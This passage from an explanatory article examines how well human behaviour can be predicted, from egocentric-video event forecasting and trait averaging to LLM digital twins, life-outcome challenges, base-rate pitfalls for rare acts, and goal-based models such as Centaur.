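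The models also had an advantage over the repetition baseline because they made three predictions each time and only the best one counted, while repetition made just one. When Meng and colleagues scored only the prediction that each model rated most likely, the top score for the volunteer's next event fell from 0.38 to 0.28, compared with 0.21 for repetition. More than half of the best model's lead over repetition therefore came from the extra guesses.

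The volunteer and four other people took the same test for 24 moments. For each moment, they watched the preceding 30 seconds of video and read the same 50 events as the models. The four observers averaged 0.28, the volunteer scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.35. With so few moments, these differences could be due to chance. But even the volunteer scored poorly, despite knowing their own habits and perhaps remembering some of the events. This suggests that the models' low scores are partly due to the difficulty of the task, and that knowing someone well may not be enough to do much better.

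### Why more history helped so little

Meng and colleagues tested whether a longer record would help by giving one model between 1 and about 30,000 past events. Most of the improvement came within the first 100, which cover less than ten minutes at the finest level of detail. Either older events contain little extra information about what happens next, or the model couldn't find the useful parts among so much detail. LongNAP's results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right, because removing its ability to search its old notes reduced its average score from 0.38 to 0.32 in a test on five people.

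Longer histories even made the model worse at predicting what the volunteer would say. Its score fell from 0.27 with ten past events to 0.16 with the longest history. With a long history, it tended to write something safe, such as that the volunteer would continue the discussion, instead of predicting the actual words as it did with a short one. Its predictions improved again when the researchers told it to give specific words.

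Broad activities were also harder to predict than small actions. The table shows the scores for the volunteer's next event at each level.

| Average length of event | Example | Best model | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tasting a slice of pork | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 1 minute | Getting ready to sleep with earplugs | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 7.5 minutes | Cooking a vegetable stir-fry | 0.36 | 0.20 |
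| 24 minutes | Going out for a fast-food meal | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 39 minutes | Working out at the gym | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Broader events were harder to predict here because the horizon grew as the descriptions became broader. Ten of the smallest events last less than a minute, while ten of the broadest cover about seven hours. If the horizon stays the same, broader descriptions make prediction easier, so it is usually easier to predict that someone will have dinner than to predict each mouthful. Someone eating pork will probably take another bite in the next five seconds. But when the whole meal counts as one event, the next event is whatever they do after it, so the predictor has to foresee a change of activity. For the same reason, it is harder to predict the next place someone will go than where they will be in an hour.

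In the EgoLife recordings, by contrast, the models did worst at the finest level, where about half the events were speech. They scored well on broad activities partly because the participants' activities were very similar to one another, which made a random guess better than the scoring method assumed. Calculating b for EgoLife itself lowered the scores for broad activities from about 0.38 to 0.25.

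Many of the worst predictions for the volunteer came at moments of change. The models predicted more work when the volunteer was about to stop to eat, sleep or leave, or predicted leaving when the volunteer was about to stay. One model predicted that the volunteer would pay the bill, leave a restaurant and walk across campus, but the volunteer instead bought a curry product online, tidied the table and set up a new laptop. Some interruptions start with something the person happens to see. One EgoLife participant broke off a conversation about crafts to look at flowers on a shelf, and a model that reads only descriptions of past events has little chance of predicting that.

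### Broken legs and other breaks in routine

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of how predictions from habit can fail. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula may have been right about the professor's habits, but we should now ignore it. Meehl also warned against overriding formulas too readily, because experts who make exceptions to a statistical rule often predict less accurately than the rule alone.

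Rare exceptions can cause most of a predictor's loss. Suppose a woman goes to work on 19 working days in 20, and a predictor gives this a probability of 0.95 every day. Its logarithmic score is 0.07 bits when she goes and 4.3 bits when she doesn't, so the 5 per cent of days when she stays at home account for about three quarters of its loss. Another year of attendance records would hardly reduce the loss, but finding out each morning whether she was ill or had booked the day off could remove most of it.

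Some changes last, so a predictor needs a rule for how quickly to drop the old pattern. One of the Danish students moved home around the 20th week of recording, after about 140 nights at the old address. A predictor that chose the most common place in the whole record would go on predicting the old address for another 140 nights. A predictor that used only the last seven nights would switch after four. However, it would also switch if the student spent four nights on holiday, and would then need several nights to switch back.

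A predictor can still use a stable routine to make predictions months ahead. On 1 December, it could say that at 3:20 on 14 March the woman will probably be in the area where she usually is at that hour of the week. If people are in their usual area 70 per cent of the time, and her routine has a 1 per cent chance of changing permanently each week, the chance that it survives the 15 weeks is 0.99^15, or 0.86. The chance that it survives and she is in her usual area is 0.86 × 0.70, or about 0.60.

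With more data about her life, a powerful optimiser could anticipate many of the exceptions. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* suggests that emails, calendars, class schedules and social media may be necessary to predict accurately where people will go next. A dentist's appointment may be in her calendar weeks before it takes her away from work, and a text message may show that a friend has cancelled lunch. But if her son falls ill at school and a teacher phones her at 11:00, a prediction made the day before could at best have included a small chance of such an event.

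## Predicting from a profile of the person

A record of the woman's habits is little help in predicting how she will respond to something new, such as her employer offering her a job in another city. A predictor could instead use a profile, which is general information about her such as her age, family, work, personality, opinions and plans, to work out what someone like her would do. Her friends do this when they say she would never move away from her sister.

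### Why traits predict averages better than single acts

A personality trait is a lasting tendency, such as being talkative or anxious, which psychologists usually measure with a questionnaire. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that knowing someone's traits helps little in predicting what they will do in a particular situation. The correlation between a trait score and behaviour on a single occasion rarely exceeded about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that someone who scores above the median for talkativeness has about a 60 per cent chance of talking more than the median guest at a particular dinner, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

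Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that one occasion is too few to judge by. He showed for several kinds of response that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions, according to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*. How much a woman talks at one dinner also depends on who sits next to her and how tired she is. Such variations tend to cancel out over time, so her average behaviour is more predictable than her behaviour at any one moment, as W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* explains.

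We can calculate how much averaging helps. Suppose a trait score has a correlation of r_1 with behaviour on any one occasion, and behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation of ρ (rho). If every measure has a variance of 1, the covariance between the trait score and the sum of n occasions is n × r_1, and the variance of that sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the trait and the total, which is the same as its correlation with the average:

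r_n = r_1 √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With r_1 = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 0.3 × 4.47 / 1.70, or about 0.79. The talkative woman now has about a 79 per cent chance of talking more than the median guest over 20 dinners. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right, because a trait can be a weak predictor of behaviour at one dinner but a strong predictor over a year of dinners.

Averaging helps much less with a specific prediction. Suppose the predictor skips the questionnaire and uses the woman's average over 20 past dinners to predict the next one. The same formula applies with ρ in place of r_1, and the correlation is only 0.26. Even an endless record of past dinners would raise it only to √0.1, or 0.32. More history gives a better estimate of her average, but the next dinner will still differ from that average. To do better, the predictor has to know something about that dinner, such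 as who else is coming, and how she in particular responds to those people.

### Building and testing a digital twin

A digital twin is a model, now usually a language model, that receives data about one real person and has to answer or act as that person would. It can use much more information than the few scores a questionnaire produces. To test a twin, researchers hold back some of the person's answers, give the twin the same questions, and count how often the two agree. They may also question the person again some weeks later, because a wrong prediction counts less against the twin if the person's own answer changes.

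Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, which produced an average of 6,491 words. The researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They gave the twins 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's attitudes and circumstances. The twins chose the same answer as the person 68.85 per cent of the time. When the people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

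That figure should be compared with the accuracy of predicting the most common answer, which requires no information about the person, and not only with the 27 per cent expected from random guessing. A 2026 version of the study, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, includes the common-answer baseline.

| Predictor | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
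| Twin given basic demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' responses | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone is already 75 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Adding demographics barely improves on this. Using the interview closes half of the remaining gap, and using both the interview and survey answers closes two thirds. So the twins capture some information about the individuals, but less than the 85 per cent figure suggests.

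A predictor can be right about a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose a woman is unsure about a yes-or-no question and says yes 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. If she is asked twice, her answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time.

Park and colleagues also found that an interview contains the direct answer to about one survey question in ten, and gives the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

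The twins were worse at predicting what people did. Participants played five games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from the person's by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every person gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played two weeks apart. The interviews improved predictions of what people said about themselves, but not of how generous they were.

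### Splitting an answer into signal and noise

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) worked out how much of a twin's accuracy comes from knowing the person. Their main dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They answered some of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

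Ahn and colleagues put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and split each one into the item mean, which is the average answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people give an average of 60 when asked how much they would enjoy a jazz concert, and one woman answers 85. Her deviation is +25. If her twin predicts 62, the error of 23 points may look reasonable, but the twin has captured only 2 of the 25 points that set her apart. For every person and question, the researchers subtracted the item mean from both the person's answer and the twin's. They then calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations, which is the share of the variation between people that the twins' predictions can explain.

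Some of a person's deviation may be temporary. If the woman says 75 when she answers again, her deviation has fallen from +25 to +15. The part that lasts is stable signal, and the rest is noise, which might come from her mood or from not having a firm opinion. Two answers from one person can't separate these exactly, but many pairs of answers can. Let s be the stable part and e1 and e2 the noise on the two occasions, so that the deviations are s + e1 and s + e2. If the noise is independent and equally large each time, the two deviations have only s in common, and their correlation is

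variance of s / (variance of s + variance of e)

This is the stable share of the variation. It is also the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach from stable facts about a person. In Twin-2K-500 it was 61.2 per cent, leaving 38.8 per cent as noise. A predictor that knew about temporary things, such as the woman's headache on the day of the survey, might do better.

The twins, which used the language model GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.28 per cent of the variation, or about 9 per cent of what stable facts could explain. They were also less accurate than a baseline that predicted each person's answer from the other participants' average. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the baseline scored 75.56 and the twins 72.65. The people's own repeated answers scored 81.63. The baseline also scored between 1.1 and 1.9 points higher than the twins in three other datasets. It has the advantage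 of using other people's answers to the same question. If nobody has answered the question yet, a twin may be the only option.

The small amount that the twins explained was not due to chance. In another dataset of new studies on people from the same pool, the best twins explained 4.44 per cent of the variation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the predictions among people 10,000 times, the figure never rose above 0.036 per cent.

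### What the twins missed

The stable signal also has two parts. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 came from how a person responds to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and only a tenth of the question-specific part. Personality traits may still be important, because the questions covered many unrelated subjects. A trait such as anxiety would affect only some of the answers, so its effect would count mostly as question-specific.

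People's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the question-specific part, so much of it is predictable to anyone who has already asked the person the same question. A profile usually doesn't contain that answer, so the predictor has to infer it from other information.

Part of the problem is how language models use the profile. Ahn and colleagues gave the same profiles to a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that learns a modest weight for each piece of information. It explained 15.35 per cent of the variation, almost three times as much as the twins did. The regression had an advantage, because it was trained on other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and the twins were given none. Even so, its result shows that the profiles contained more useful information than the twins used. But 15.35 per cent is only a quarter of the ceiling, so a better model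 might not be enough without a better profile.

Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on human answers made the twins worse at telling people apart. The Twin-2K-500 model recovered 5.67 percentage points of the question-specific signal before fine-tuning and 0.52 afterwards. In the dataset of new studies, the figure fell from 4.31 to 1.71, even though the twins' answers became almost as varied as human ones. The model had learned how much people differ, but it often predicted unusual answers for the wrong people.

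In a third dataset, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57 per cent of the variation in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.73 per cent in new studies. A similar kind of model without this training explained 1.77 per cent in the new studies. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model may have done well because its training data came from the same study as the test.

### How both findings can hold

Much of the disagreement comes from how accuracy is scored. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, explain that a common measure gives a twin 83 per cent for answering 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5. They describe a test of the Twin-2K-500 twins on 19 new studies in which random answers scored 62.9 per cent. Twins with no profile scored 73.4 per cent, those with only demographics 74.6 per cent, and those with the full profile 74.8 per cent. When the researchers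 measured how well the twins ranked people on each question, the average correlation was 0.197.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that a set of predictions could still reproduce an experiment's results even if we shuffled them between people. Predicting averages correctly therefore isn't evidence that a digital twin can predict what a named person will do.

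Scoring can't explain everything, because Park and colleagues' twins beat the most common answer by about 10 percentage points. The other main difference is how closely the questions relate to the profile. In Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific signal on ten questions about support for various policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 others, although both sets had a similar amount of stable signal. A profile that includes someone's politics is much more useful for predicting their views on taxes than whether they would enjoy a particular advert. The General Social Survey has many questions about politics, religion and work, which are topics people tend to talk about in a two-hour interview.

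Other studies support this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone. The twins answered 183 questions held back from the same survey, and the correlation reached 0.590, three times the figure for the 19 new studies. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the information they gave to twins answering a personality questionnaire. The parts of the profile relevant to personality worked almost as well as the whole profile, while demographics alone did much worse.

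Better language models have made less difference. In Park and colleagues' study, the interview twins matched 68.85 per cent of answers in 2024 and 69.4 per cent with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, though the two versions aren't exactly comparable. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

A more capable model may even have too much knowledge to imitate someone accurately. When Zhang and Ma's twins were asked to estimate the number of African countries, those based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases, though most of the people they represented would have had to guess.

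Short public posts have so far worked poorly as a basis for predicting a person's answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person, and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as that person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. For openness to new experiences, for example, the model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.47 without them.

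People with unusual personalities were often the hardest to predict. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. GPT-4 seems to have rated nearly everyone as fairly open, which was right for most people in the sample. All four models were small or several years old, so newer ones may infer more from the posts, but giving the models more text didn't reliably reduce the error.

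These results suggest that, for the woman with the job offer, a broad profile would move a forecast only slightly away from what most people in her position do. A single relevant fact, for example that she has been looking at flats in the other city, could improve the forecast more than hundreds of answers about her personality.

### Life outcomes years ahead

Most twins answer questions about the present. Predicting how someone's life will turn out is a different problem, because the person and their circumstances have years to change. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the largest early test, the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes, using data from a study of thousands of American families who had a child around 2000. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple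 benchmark model's. The size of the error depended strongly on which family a model was predicting, and only weakly on the team's technique.

One of the outcomes was school grades at 15, which for the boy called Charles were much lower than predicted. The teams could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. The measure of accuracy was R², which is 0 for predicting the average grade for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. Lundberg and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.19. Because R² is based on squared errors, the best model's typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). If predicting the average were typically wrong by 0.60 grade points, the best model would typically be wrong by 0.54.

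To find out why predictions had failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed a group of families chosen to include many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than predicted. They didn't tell the main interviewer which children these were. Some predictions failed because of events after the last survey. A girl they call Bella had a stable home and a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

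In other cases, the survey had missed important facts that already existed. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address in the area of a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

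These explanations are plausible, but the families gave them after the events, and many children do well at school after losing a parent. Knowing about the death would probably have lowered Bella's predicted grades without making her later life certain. Each child also seemed to need a different extra question, and the interviews didn't reveal a small set of questions that would have fixed most of the errors.

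Another difficulty is that each added question multiplies the number of possible profiles. Even if each of the 12,942 survey features available to the teams could take only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible profiles, a number with 3,896 digits. No two children are likely to have the same profile, so a model has to infer which differences matter, and 2,121 examples are very few for that.

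### Eleven million birthdays' worth of records

Larger datasets might solve that problem. Denmark and the Netherlands keep detailed official records on everyone who lives there, and researchers have used these records to predict individual lives. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that reads the events in a Danish person's life in order, much as a language model reads words. Given events up to the end of 2015, it estimates the chance that the person will survive the next four years. The researchers compared it with life tables, regression and other neural networks on people aged 30 to 55, whose deaths are hard to predict. It did better for people with more health events in their records, while the length of the whole record made no significant difference. This suggests that relevant information matters here as well.

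*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, an outcome that people partly choose. One version of the task used official records on about 5.9 million people, including their income, work, housing and family networks. The other used a survey that also asked about health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children. Outcomes were known for 1,382 of the people surveyed.

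The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who actually had one, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model using official records had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent, for an F1 of 0.59. Among 1,000 typical people, about 150 had a child. The model would flag about 175 of the 1,000, correctly for 96 and wrongly for 79, and it would miss the other 54 who had a child. The best survey model had a precision of 91 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent, for an F1 of 0.76.

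Both scores were about three times as high as those of a simple demographic model, but that model was a weak baseline. It scored 0.19 on the official records, while predicting a child for everyone would score 0.26. A much stronger baseline used only what people said about whether and when they intended to have children. It scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38 per cent of the submitted models beat it.

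The survey's advantage partly reflects a higher base rate, since 22 per cent of its participants had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the official records. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, still slightly above the 0.59 for the records. The survey was small, but it asked people about their plans, which the millions of official records didn't include.

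More advanced methods didn't help. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the official records, slightly below the winning model, which combined many simple decision trees. Extra training data made little difference beyond about 100,000 people. Combining the best models didn't improve the score either, and the top five models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child.

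Some of the remaining error comes from chance in human reproduction. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much by simulating people who never changed their minds about having a child and always acted on their intentions. Chance determined how many months a couple took to conceive, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whether contraception failed. Even a model that knew everyone's age, partnership status and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The highest achievable score for real people is probably lower, because people change their minds and couples separate, although medical data might predict some of what is random in the simulation.

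A three-year window also makes this a fairly loose prediction. If births were spread evenly over the 36 months, predicting the month would require another 5.2 bits of information.

### Why most warnings about rare acts are wrong

Many of the acts people most want to predict are much rarer than having a child. Suppose 1 per cent of people will commit a certain crime in the next year, and a test is right about 90 per cent of those who will commit it and 90 per cent of those who won't. Among 10,000 people, 100 will commit the crime, and the test flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. Of the 1,080 people it flags, only 90, or about 8 per cent, will commit the crime.

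A flag still raises the estimated risk that a person will commit the crime from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. An 8 per cent risk might justify offering someone help, but it would be a poor reason to lock them up. For a flag to be right half the time, the test would have to clear 99.1 per cent of the people who won't commit the crime, instead of 90 per cent.

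A narrower prediction is even less likely to be right. If a flagged person is equally likely to commit the crime on any day of the year, the chance that they will do it on a given day is about 1 in 4,400.

Combining several tests can help a great deal if they make independent errors. Each flag from a test like this multiplies the odds by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99, so one flag raises the probability to 8 per cent, two to 45 per cent and three to 88 per cent. But tests based on the same profile tend to be wrong about the same people, as the best models in the Dutch challenge often were. A second test is most useful if it uses new information, such as a message in which the person describes what they are planning.

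## Predicting from goals, rules and limited options

A message about someone's plans is useful because people usually try to do what they plan. More generally, a predictor that knows what a woman wants, what she believes and what she is able to do can often work out her next act without knowing anything about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The predictor treats her as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires someone in her position would have, and predicts that she will do what makes sense given them. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which uses physical states and the laws of nature, as a full simulation does, and with the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

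In one of Dennett's examples, a Martian who predicts people's behaviour using only physics competes with an ordinary human. Both hear a woman take a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour. She asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying wine. The Martian could predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and would be amazed that the human managed without one.

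Dennett accepted that this method usually can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may predict very reliably which side the politician will take.

### Why outcomes are easier to foresee than moves

*Belief in Intelligence* explains this with a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and they would guess the same move if the grandmaster were playing instead. But they can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn, but can be confident of arriving. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived in another district and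 took a different route.

One reader objected that a pinball also reaches the hole at the bottom by an unpredictable route, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another pointed out that gravity doesn't make water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A driver, by contrast, will go north for a mile to reach a road that leads south, so the visitor learns something from knowing the destination that they couldn't learn from the direction of each turn.

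Knowing someone's goal helps to predict a particular act well only if few acts serve that goal. Suppose a predictor is 95 per cent sure that someone will choose an act that serves their goal, but has no reason to favour one such act over another. If there is only one such act, the predictor can name it with 95 per cent confidence. If there are four, its best guess has a 24 per cent chance of being right, and if there are 50, about 2 per cent. Almost any sentence the woman might say on the afternoon of 14 March would serve her goals equally well, so knowing her goals hardly helps to predict what she will say.

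A powerful optimiser has an advantage over a human predictor here, because it is better at working out which acts serve a goal. If a chess position has only one winning move, a weak player may miss it, but a strong chess program will find it and can predict that Kasparov will probably play it. To predict a weaker player, the program would also need to know what kinds of move that player tends to miss.

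### From ten acts to one

Incentives, promises, laws and schedules can leave a person with few sensible options. Suppose a woman finishes work at 5:15 and has to collect her son from an after-school club that closes at 6:00. The table lists ten things she could do.

| Possible act | What the predictor knows |
|---|---|
| Walk to the club | The walk takes 70 minutes |
| Take the train | The next one leaves at 5:50 and takes 20 minutes |
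| Cycle | Her bicycle is at home |
| Ask her sister to collect him | Her sister is abroad |
| Drive a company van | She has no driving licence |
| Send a colleague | The club hands children over only to people on its list |
| Work until 7:00 | The club charges £2 for every minute a parent is late |
| Go to the gym first | She promised her son that she would be on time |
| Take a taxi | It costs £18 and arrives at 5:40 |
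| Take the bus | It costs £2 and arrives at 5:45 |

The first four acts won't get her son collected on time, so the predictor can almost ignore them. The next four are possible, but each would mean breaking a law, a rule or a promise, or paying a large charge. People sometimes do these things, so the predictor might give each act a 2 per cent probability. That leaves 92 per cent for the bus and the taxi. If she would usually rather save £16 than five minutes, the bus might get 83 per cent and the taxi 9 per cent. The average logarithmic score would be about 1 bit, compared with 3.3 bits for treating all ten acts as equally likely.

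This method can predict something she has never done before. If the bus drivers are on strike, you can predict from her goal that she will take a taxi, even though a record of her habits would still suggest the bus. The prediction also depends on what she believes, because if she hasn't heard about the strike, she will probably walk to the bus stop first.

The most serious mistake would be to leave an act off the list. A colleague who lives near the club might offer her a lift, and a predictor that had considered only these ten acts would have given that no chance. A predictor should therefore keep some probability for acts it hasn't thought of. The other facts can also change over a long period, although the club's closing time and the law on driving will probably be the same in three months. Someone who could change the charge for lateness could make her more likely to be on time, but they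 would then be influencing her as well as predicting her.

### How much of a choice a theory can predict

In experiments, researchers can fix the options and payoffs, which makes it easier to measure how well goals predict choices. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested a theory on 23,137 choices from 486 simple games. In each game, two players chose from three options at the same time, and the payoffs depended on both choices. Under the theory, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others try to outthink those players. In these games, the theory's best guess was always the option with the highest average payoff against a random opponent. In one game, those averages were 40, 33 and 63 points, so the theory predicted the third option.

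To judge the theory, Fudenberg and colleagues compared its error with two others. One was the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The other was the lowest error that any rule could achieve from the same information, which they estimated by looking up what other people had done in exactly the same game. They defined the theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

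This gives the share of the predictable variation that the theory captures. The table shows results for games and two other tasks. Errors are the share of wrong predictions for games and the average squared error for the other two tasks.

| Task | Naive rule | Theory | Lowest achievable | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which no option was always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
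| Games in which one option was well ahead on average | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Putting a price on a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Inventing a series of coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The games support the point about Kasparov and the airport. People's choices were much easier to predict when one option was clearly the best way to win points.

In the lottery task, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule used the lottery's average payout as its prediction. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, in which people can treat gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. With the best-fitting settings, a 90 per cent chance of the first of two prizes carried a weight of only about 61 per cent.

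A nearly complete theory can still predict individuals badly. The lottery theory makes the same prediction for everyone, but people differ. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups using their answers to five other lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to 55. So a predictor that already uses almost all the information about the lottery can still improve by learning about the person.

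*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several papers found economic theories nearly complete on the papers' own data. Some of these theories may succeed partly because they are flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which lowers a theory's score if the theory also allows many predictions that fit the data poorly.

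### Centaur and its critics

Most theories of this kind cover one type of task. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a single model to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. They wrote out each session as text and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

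The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent. Its average logarithmic score was 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.81 for specialised psychological models and 0.84 for Llama without the extra training (lower is better). This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It did better than those models in all but one of the experiments they covered, and also in experiments it hadn't trained on, such as a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships.

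One of the specialised models shows how a predictor can turn a goal into probabilities. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and wants to win as often as possible. The model gives each machine a value V, which it updates after every play by adding α(r − V), where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is how quickly the person learns. The probability of choosing machine 1 is

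e^(βV₁) / (e^(βV₁) + e^(βV₂))

where β is how consistently the person picks the better machine. Let α be 0.5, β be 2.5 and both values start at 0.5. If the person wins on machine 1, V₁ rises to 0.75 and the chance of choosing it again is 65 per cent. If they lose, V₁ falls to 0.25 and the chance is 35 per cent.

Binz and colleagues gave the specialised models the same values of α, β and similar parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each individual.

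Other critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend enough on what people are trying to do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that much of its advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions removed, and again with a false instruction always to answer "J". It still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four. When the researchers removed everything except the choices, it was still ahead on two. Centaur predicted choices better with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

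A model may predict someone's next choice equally well from their goals or from the pattern of their past choices. The difference matters more over a longer horizon, because the model has to continue without data on what the person actually did. Namazova and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 plays, the payout rates swapped. People normally notice and switch machines within several plays. A model that predicts the last choice again is right on most plays, since people rarely switch, but it may never switch if it has to produce a whole series by itself. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices, some runs stayed with the first machine to the end, and others seemed to choose at random.

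Binz and colleagues had run similar tests on other tasks and found behaviour much like that of humans, including a similar amount of exploration in one gambling task. Namazova and colleagues tested the same gambling task and found clear differences.

Centaur can also fail when conditions are unusual. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. A predictor may not need one, but without it, success on familiar tasks is weaker evidence that the model will work in new situations. Centaur also had no information about people's age, personality or lives, so we can learn little from its results about what a richer profile could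 add.

### Predicting how a judge will vote

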